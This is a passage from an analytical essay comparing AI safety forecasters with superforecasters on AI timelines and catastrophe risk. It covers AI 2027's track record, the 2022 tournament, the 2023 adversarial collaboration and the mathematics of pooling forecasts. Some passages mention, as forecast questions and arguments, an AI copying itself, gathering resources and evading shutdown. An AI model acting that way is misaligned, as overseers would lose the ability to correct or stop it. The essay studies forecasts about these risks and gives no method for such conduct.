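Their worst benchmark miss was SWE-bench Verified. They had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. They did much better than the survey on revenue, predicting $18 billion for OpenAI when the actual figure was about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. They had also imagined one company leading its rivals by three to nine months, but now estimate that the lead is at most two months.

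The overall grade depends heavily on the authors' choices. If they had averaged the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories, the grade would have been 75%, or 84% using the median. They reported the less flattering figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They had also originally shared a graph with an error in it for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace their model actually implied.

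In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that the very low grade for AI's effect on research speed, 17%, mostly reflected a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. If AI was helping less at that point than the forecasters thought, it could improve at the predicted rate and still be behind schedule.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. The grade may have risen partly because the group had dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They judged the section on coding automation in early 2026 very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. Their largest error was on public concern, which had also been one of the survey's largest errors.

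Several of the project's staff had also entered the 2025 survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 ranked forecasters, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3 appeared. These are strong results, but they cover only the staff who agreed to publish their names. Lifland kept his own entry anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved.

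### How their timelines have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some early entries are reconstructed from forecasts on similar questions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
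|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The authors' most likely single year had been 2027, but their medians were later, although news reports in early 2026 described the latest change as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. For example, if someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 15% chance in each of the next two years, their most likely year is 2027 but their median is the end of 2029.

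A forecaster who has taken in all the available evidence should find it hard to predict which way they will next revise their forecast. Both men made long runs of revisions in one direction. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly to AI progress. In 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that also surprised the tournament's superforecasters. Until then he had discounted early dates because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them.

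AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both AGI medians earlier again, by about a year and a half, citing faster progress in coding as the main reason. By August 2026 the authors had three ways of estimating when AI would automate coding, based on task length, programmers' speed and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made them somewhat more confident. But they had chosen the inputs to all three themselves, and they admitted that they might have been subconsciously confirming what they already believed.

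Less than three months later, they made a much larger revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will likely arrive in 2027.

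If the factor of 1.7 is right, forecasters whom many people consider extreme had been too cautious. However, the figure is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The new forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so no one will be able to score them if governments or companies do.

### The missing comparison

None of these results show whether AI safety forecasters are better than superforecasters. No matched group of superforecasters answered the 2025 survey, and the superforecasters who did badly on the 2022 tournament's AI questions had a harder task than the survey's respondents. They were forecasting up to three years ahead, before ChatGPT existed, while the survey's respondents were forecasting about one year ahead and already knew about models trained to reason step by step.

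The respondents were also self-selected, and people who follow a newsletter on AI progress are probably better informed than a typical member of any profession. Well-known successes have a similar selection problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right" about a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI. It immediately lists exceptions, such as expecting AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 when this happened in 2022. The post still looks impressive, but the praise comes from one of his co-authors, and people remember the post because it turned out well. If 100 people write such scenarios and each has a 2% chance of looking very accurate by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will.

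*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This agrees with the tournament's results, but Todd is assessing his own forecasts as well as others', and AI experts are not the same group as AI safety forecasters.

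The timeline forecast behind *AI 2027* allows a more direct comparison on when AI will become a superhuman coder. The company FutureSearch, which contributed to the forecast, expected this to take about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters did (FutureSearch, 2025). The outcome will show who was closer, but one question can't establish who forecasts better in general.

AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026. The survey closed on 25 January, and the answers won't all be known until the year ends. In her own published forecasts for 2026, Cotra expects OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $110 billion, with an 80% chance that it exceeds $60 billion. She puts the chance of nearly full automation of AI research at 10%. She also names five tasks that AI will probably manage by the end of 2026 and five that it probably won't, and expects to get four of the five right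 in each set. The new survey will provide a second year of evidence about forecasters in the AI safety community, but comparing them with superforecasters will still require superforecasters' answers to the same questions.

A fair test would recruit three equal-sized groups: superforecasters chosen for their tournament records, AI safety forecasters chosen for their work on AI risk, and AI domain experts from outside that community. Everyone would answer every question, with the same background information, pay and deadline. The shared deadline matters because a model released halfway through, as o3 was, gives late respondents an advantage. The organisers would fix the scoring rule in advance and score a simple trend extrapolation alongside the three groups. Someone who made no forecasts in the contest would judge how each question resolved.

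The questions should cover revenue, accidents, regulation and public opinion as well as benchmarks, and include some where the likely error is to expect too much of AI. Half could resolve after one year and half after three. The test would need a lot of them. Suppose one group's pooled forecast is better by 0.02 in Brier score on average, and the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about

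(2.8 × 0.10/0.02)² = 196

independent questions, and more if many of them depend on the same advances in AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute already has much of what such a test needs, because it puts the same questions to LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The easiest way to get the missing comparison may be to add a group of AI safety forecasters to that panel and report their results separately.

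## Why the groups disagree about catastrophe, and whether track records can settle it

The two groups in the 2022 tournament were further apart on AI catastrophe than on AI benchmarks. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

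| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

If the foundation's threshold for acting against extinction were a 2% probability, it would act if it relied on the experts' forecast but not if it relied on the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

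The groups agreed much more on questions with a historical record. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, points out that they gave similar answers about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, which have few or no precedents.

Only part of the gap comes from doubts about whether AGI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is still a third of the experts' 3%, which doesn't assume that AGI will arrive.

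Critics had a simpler explanation, that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for concern. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most, noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. The organisers had also spread the debate over 59 questions. McCluskey found that many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Alexander also doubted that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions was enough.

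### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to name evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants, whom the institute expected to put it above 10%, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of these researchers.

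The concerned group was therefore much closer to the AI safety community than the tournament's experts had been. But the institute chose both groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure the gap between typical superforecasters and typical AI safety forecasters. The sceptics had also already taken part in one long debate without being persuaded.

Over the project's eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarise the other's view and suggest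 crux questions. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe included extinction and a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
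| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Among the sceptics, five moved up and four moved down. Much of the small convergence therefore came from concerned participants reacting to the news, and almost none came from the sceptics. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the version of the study published in *Risk Analysis*, has the phrase "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle.

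The definition of catastrophe wasn't the main obstacle either. Participants also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, which wouldn't require killing the last survivors. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptical group's was 1%.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first, suggested by critics, was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side.

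The sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. They also expected people to notice dangerous AI and respond. The concerned participants replied that survival also requires many things to go right, and that past frequencies are a poor guide to a technology this new. They thought nobody knew how to make advanced AI pursue its developers' intentions, and that competition would make companies careless. They also relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

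Each side's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched what the other side had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the critics' explanation, which seems about right. But they judged the match themselves, and a stricter test would have had outsiders guess which side had written each summary. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the project noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the first point on that group's own list, that survival needs many things to go right.

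The unequal hours are also a reason for some doubt. The sceptics had extra reading and expert sessions, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts, so if one side failed to study the other's case, it may have been the concerned side.

### Events by 2030

Perhaps the groups disagree because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should agree more once they know what happened. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four more detailed questions. All but one of the questions resolve by 2030.

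The table gives the median forecasts for some of the most informative questions. The last two columns show the probability of existential catastrophe if the event happens, for comparison with starting points of 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
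| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

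The METR question did the most to narrow the disagreement between the two sides. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake put the chance of the METR finding at 15% and Yael at 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a combined probability of about 22%.

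1. If METR reports the finding, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap grows to 30.3 points.
2. If it doesn't, Blake goes to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points.
3. The expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points.

So learning the answer should narrow the gap by about one point. On the researchers' logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%, which they round to 5%. For this pair, all of the convergence comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

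A forecast as low as the sceptics' leaves little room for expected change. Someone who gives a catastrophe 0.1% can't also see more than a 10% chance of soon moving above 1%, because those cases alone would add up to more than 0.1%. But this arithmetic explains only part of the small effect. If the two sides had agreed that some event would make catastrophe likely, and disagreed only about whether it would happen, that event would have been an excellent crux. They found no such event, and they disagreed about what the evidence would mean as well as what evidence to expect.

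The clearest example is the question about alignment researchers. If those researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts. Learning the answer should widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. Among questions resolving by 2030, both groups would learn the most from a change of mind among people they already trusted. They probably saw such a change as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up, rather than as a view to copy.

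Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant on each side would learn nothing about catastrophe from whether US economic growth averaged 4% up to 2030, whether the government required AI models to be tested before release, or whether AI became a partisan issue.

These conditional forecasts are fragile. One question asked how the risk would change after two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median forecast was 37% after ten minutes' thought. In the version that allowed an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the starting forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their forecasts very little, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of attention from policymakers.

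The researchers asked about each event separately, so a combination of events might close more of the gap. In the later study of conditional trees, superforecasters expected that seeing four warnings together would multiply their extinction forecast almost elevenfold. Someone who started at 0.1% would still be at only about 1%.

### A longer horizon

The two groups largely agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic chose 2450 and three sceptics answered "never".

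The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Even if AI could do more than 95% of human cognitive tasks, many important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI might need robots to gain control of physical resources, and robots might improve more slowly than software. Powerful AI might also stay mostly unused because it cost too much or because societies decided against it. The median sceptic gave this last possibility a 20.4% chance, while the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

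One participant suggested asking about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The researchers' list of bad outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe before 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any outcome on the list before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
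| Any outcome on the list, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any outcome on the list, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any outcome on the list within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole, because a different person can be in the middle each time.)

Rosenberg and colleagues present the last row as substantial evidence that the groups agree more over the long run. But the last row covers more outcomes than the first, as well as a longer period. Adding the milder outcomes alone cuts the ratio between the groups' probabilities from about 170 to under 5, but it widens the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. Only the longer period brings the gap down to 10 points. The groups also worry about different outcomes. For the period before 2100, the concerned participants gave a 12% probability to AI deliberately causing extinction, while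 the sceptics gave it 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned participants, 4% against 2%, to misuse of AI making life much worse.

No one has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3023, so the last row is weak evidence about the world. The second row is more useful to a foundation. If the foundation cares about severe harm this century and not only extinction, it can act without deciding who is right, because even the sceptics' 7.6% is well above a 2% threshold. Several sceptics saw their own forecasts this way, and one wrote that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk".

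### Different starting points

The fourth explanation was that the groups disagreed about how to reason in general, not only about AI. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary for AI to wipe out humanity or for humanity to survive alongside something much more intelligent.

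One concerned participant described the difference as a choice of default. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong before everyone dies and multiply their probabilities. With four steps at 20% each, the risk is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%

Concerned participants list the things that must go right for people to survive. With three steps at 90% each, the risk is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27%

The numbers are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' actual medians, and no single step looks unreasonable. Multiplying is valid in both cases if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, which is easy to forget. If the first step has a 20% chance but makes each of the other three 70% likely, the first calculation gives 6.9% instead of 0.16%. The concerned list has the same weakness, because a society that manages the first step well may be better at the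 next two.

A foundation can use this to test a forecaster of either kind by asking for both lists and checking whether the two calculations give roughly the same risk. If they don't, the forecaster's estimate depends on how they framed the problem.

It is less clear whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments in general, as Rosenberg and colleagues suggest it does. A commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that nobody had checked whether the group reasons this way about other subjects. Another thought the group did so only because of its position, since someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the past.

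### What short-run accuracy can show

Accurate short-term forecasters didn't agree about catastrophe, so a foundation couldn't simply follow them. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's 38 resolved questions and found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that the two are unrelated, because so few questions give a noisy measure of skill. Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern about AI is 0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in the accuracy scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The correlation one should expect to see is

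0.3 × √0.2 = 0.13

With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the tournament could have detected a strong link but would probably have missed one this modest.

The experts' better record on AI benchmarks supports only part of their case for catastrophe. A forecast of catastrophe combines a view of how fast AI will improve with a view of what powerful AI will do, and benchmarks test only the first. If the superforecasters' only mistake was to underestimate AI progress, correcting it should raise their extinction forecast from 0.38% to roughly the 1% they gave when told to suppose AGI by 2070. The corrected forecast might be somewhat higher if AGI comes much sooner than 2070, because there would be less time to make it safe. The superforecasters' poor benchmark forecasts are therefore a good reason to distrust their 0.38% figure, but they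 don't justify a forecast as high as 20%.

Waiting for the outcome would not help much. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it has not done so by 2100, that will be almost no evidence for either group over the other. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of that outcome at 99.62% and the experts put it at 97%, a ratio of 1.03. Even between the final medians of the 2023 groups, the ratio would be only 1.25.

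The questions that resolve in 2030 can separate the groups more sharply. The concerned group's median probability that METR will find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown is 25 times the sceptics'. If METR doesn't find this, the result would favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.3. Either result would help show which group better understands the next few years of AI, but the sceptics have said that a positive finding would raise their probability of catastrophe only to 1%.

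The tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. Researchers call this method reciprocal scoring, and the skill it measures intersubjective accuracy. The reasoning is that a careful group's median is the best available stand-in for the truth, so people who try to predict it will look for good arguments. Astral Codex Ten notes that past experiments have validated the method.

Scoring forecasters on how well they predict their group's median is much less convincing when two groups disagree as deeply as these. Suppose a superforecaster privately believes that the risk of extinction is 10% but expects the other superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. The answer that should score best is 0.4%. A high score is useful evidence that this person listened to colleagues, but it can't show whether the colleagues are right, because if the whole group shares a mistake, the best predictor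 of the group will repeat it.

The method could still expose overconfidence in predicting other people's views. In 2023 the concerned participants gave a 30% chance that the median superforecaster would put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more by 2030. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave it a 5% chance.

### Whether to ignore superforecasters on AI risk

Some AI safety forecasters argue that superforecasters' views on AI risk should not change anyone's mind. They say people should defer to someone only if that person has a good record in exactly the same field, has passed a demanding test of their knowledge of it, or makes arguments that hold up under examination. They think superforecasters meet none of these conditions.

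The superforecasters have a poor record on AI benchmarks, but the experts in the tournament underestimated the benchmark results too, and the superforecasters' predictions for the biology trial were closer than the specialists'. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so if the foundation required a record in the same field, it would have to ignore AI safety forecasters as well.

The complaint about selection is partly right. Superforecasters qualified on questions that mostly resolved within months, and doing well on those is little evidence of how well they understand machine learning. Several of the concerned participants in 2023 also had strong public records on short-run questions, so it is harder to describe the dispute as one between good and bad forecasters. But we can't infer from their records that most people in AI safety would qualify as superforecasters, and we won't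 know until they enter the same tournaments.

Whether superforecasters argue well about AI is harder to judge. McCluskey's experience in 2022 supports the critics, but the 2023 sceptics could explain the opposing case and still rejected it. Some of their comments look like misunderstandings. One sceptic described the danger as "an ASI sentience risk", where ASI means artificial superintelligence, although the usual argument requires only that an AI pursue its goals effectively, not that it feel anything. The same sceptic added, however, that "independent agency" might be another word for sentience. Good Judgment has published superforecasters' reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, so a foundation can check how well superforecasters argue about AI before it hires any.

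Such checks can be circular. Someone who believes that AI resembles a new and more intelligent species will find arguments from the slow spread of past technologies weak, and will rate superforecasters lower for using them. The critics can reply that everyone has to judge arguments using their own views, and that choosing the right comparison is the whole problem. That reply may be enough for a researcher with a well-developed view, but it doesn't help a foundation that is still deciding whose view to adopt.

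The comparison between AI and humans who drove weaker species to extinction also needs testing. Humans did not wipe out every weaker species, and one sceptic pointed out that nobody has tried to kill every last cockroach. Humans will also design AI, whereas mammoths did not design humans. But many species died out because people wanted their land or food, without anyone intending to wipe them out. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often species had died out after humans arrived, so evidence on this point can change forecasts.

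Defenders of the superforecasters also point to the AI safety community's incentives. In a comment on the institute's summary, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament argued that AI safety researchers have a reason to believe they are right, because that would make them among the most important people in history. Superforecasters, the commenter argued, would lose little by raising their forecasts from 0.1% to 2%. The commenter concluded that a complicated argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade careful people with no stake in it.

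A participant in the study objected that the sceptics had been selected for rejecting the argument. The commenter replied that the 2022 superforecasters hadn't been selected that way and hadn't changed their forecasts either. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics added that the result was still informative, since more study could have exposed holes in the sceptics' early thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points. These points all seem fair. Both groups were hard to persuade, but the 2022 group were ordinary superforecasters in poor conditions, while the 2023 group were unusually sceptical ones in good conditions. Nobody has yet tested whether ordinary superforecasters would be easier to persuade in good conditions.

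Motives are a poor guide to which group is right. Superforecasters have reputations for level-headedness, which forecasting catastrophe could damage. Neither group could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

Finally, the critics argue that groups think better when each member reports what they personally believe. If everyone adjusts towards everyone else, mistakes spread and nobody develops new ideas. This is good advice for forecasters, but it also gives a client a reason to consult superforecasters, who are less likely than a second group of AI safety researchers to have learned their views from the first group.

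The evidence therefore doesn't justify ignoring superforecasters on catastrophe or treating their forecast as the neutral one. Even Alexander, who found the sceptics' arguments unimpressive, lowered his forecast of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading the tournament's results. Other generalists are less sceptical than the superforecasters. In summer 2022 Metaculus users put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 6%, against the superforecasters' 2.13%, and a year later they had raised it to 15%. Interest in existential risk may be unusually common on that site, so a client hiring generalists still needs to consider which group they come from.

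### The forecasts of 2026

By 2026 superforecasters were at least as worried as experts about serious accidents and attacks. In the LEAP survey that closed in June, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 35% by 2035 for superforecasters and 31% for experts. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

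In 2023, too, the sceptics thought severe harm from AI was much more likely than existential catastrophe, although they thought it very unlikely that AI would kill most of humanity. An event that kills 50 people is far less severe than one that kills 800 million, so the forecast does not show that superforecasters now share the AI safety community's view of catastrophe. LEAP's experts are also not a sample of that community.

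For AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, the survey asked people to assume a particular pace of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts' forecasts were:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
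| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' forecast is five times as high for 2050 and 2100 if progress is rapid, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. The median expert attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, but 67% if progress is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a large one, a question that had also divided the groups in 2023.

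The pace of progress is the part of the dispute that track records can help with, because forecasts about it resolve within a few years. Suppose the foundation's threshold is a 2% risk of AI catastrophe by 2050, and that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. If r is the chance of rapid progress, the experts' forecasts put the risk above the threshold when

1% × (1 − r) + 5% × r > 2%

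which means when r is above 25%. LEAP's 23% for rapid progress doesn't settle this, because it was a predicted share of votes. The foundation would have to ask its own panel directly for the chance of rapid progress, and here it has good reason to prefer forecasters who have been accurate about AI.

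## Choosing the panel and combining its forecasts

A foundation that wants its own estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress has to decide whom to invite and how to combine their answers. Whether inviting both superforecasters and AI specialists produces a better forecast than inviting only one group depends on how accurate each group is and how often they make the same mistakes.

### When mixing helps

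For any set of forecasts of the same thing,

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − spread

The squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the spread, which is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their average. The spread can't be negative, so the average forecast always does at least as well as the forecasters do on average.

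Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI did reach gold-medal level, so their Brier scores were 0.955 and 0.835, an average of 0.895. Averaging the two forecasts gives 5.45%, which scores 0.894. The gain is only 0.001 because both groups were wrong in the same direction and by nearly the same amount. The experts' forecast alone scored better than the combined forecast.

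The gain from averaging is much larger when the forecasts fall on both sides of the truth. Suppose specialists predict a benchmark score of 68, generalists predict 50, and the actual score is 60. Their squared errors are 64 and 100, which average 82. The average forecast is 59, and its squared error is 1, which is 82 minus the spread of 81.

The outcome of a yes-or-no question counts as 0 or 1, so two groups' forecasts can't fall on opposite sides of it, and their average can't beat the better group on any single question. The average can still beat both groups over several questions. Suppose two events both happen, and specialists had given them 90% and 40% while generalists had given them 40% and 90%. Each group has a mean Brier score of 0.185 (lower is better). Averaging their forecasts gives 65% for each event and a score of 0.1225.

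Shared mistakes also limit what a bigger panel can achieve. Suppose everyone is equally accurate and right on average, and each person's errors have a variance of 1. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n people has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If each forecaster's error has a variance of 1 and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average forecast of a 20-person panel has an error variance of 0.525. Doubling the panel to 40 lowers this only to 0.5125. But if the 20 people come in equal numbers from two communities, with a correlation of 0.5 within each community and 0.2 between them, the variance falls to 0.375. These correlations are invented, but they illustrate how adding ten people from a second community can reduce the error variance more than adding any number from the first.

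### How much weight each group deserves

If one group is more accurate than the other, it should usually get more weight. Suppose groups A and B are both right on average when they forecast a quantity, the typical sizes of their errors (the standard deviations) are σA and σB, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. If A gets weight w and B gets 1 − w, the pooled forecast has an error variance of

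w²σA² + (1 − w)²σB² + 2w(1 − w)ρσAσB

This is smallest when

w = (σB² − ρσAσB)/(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

If σA is 1, σB is 1.5 and ρ is 0.3, the weight on A is (2.25 − 0.45)/(3.25 − 0.9), or 0.77. The table shows how the answer changes with the correlation. Group A alone would have an error variance of 1.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on A | Error variance with best weights | Error variance with equal weights |
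|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

Group B gets a positive weight only if ρ is below σA/σB, which is 0.67 here. Above that, the formula gives B a negative weight, which moves A's forecast further from B's. This is unwise with estimated figures, because a small error in the correlation could turn a sensible forecast into a wild one. A weight of zero is safer. The table also shows that a simple average can be worse than the better group alone, even at a correlation of 0.3.

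These inputs are very hard to estimate for AI. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) points out that the best weights for an average depend on how each pair of forecasters' answers vary together, given what happened. Estimating that takes many resolved questions that both groups have answered. Suppose the foundation has ten independent ones and measures a correlation of 0.3. The usual 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, which is too wide to show whether group B belongs in the pool. AI questions are also rarely independent, since a year of fast progress in language models can settle several at once.

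The group that forecasts better on one subject may forecast worse on another. In the 2022 tournament, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks but less accurate on hydrogen costs and carbon capture. The formula also assumes that neither group is biased in one direction, but both underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks. When both forecasts are too low, any weighted average of them is too low as well.

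Equal weights for the two groups are therefore a reasonable starting point for a wide range of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall. For questions about AI benchmarks, the foundation could give specialists somewhat more weight.

### Pooling forecasts that are far apart

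The choice of pooling rule affects the combined forecast little when the individual forecasts are close together, but a lot when they are far apart, as they are for catastrophe. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics ended at a median of 0.12% and the concerned participants at 20%.

The arithmetic mean of these two figures is 10.1%. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.0012 and 0.25. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 1.7%. A foundation with a 2% threshold would therefore pay for the precaution if it used the arithmetic mean, but not if it used the geometric mean of odds.

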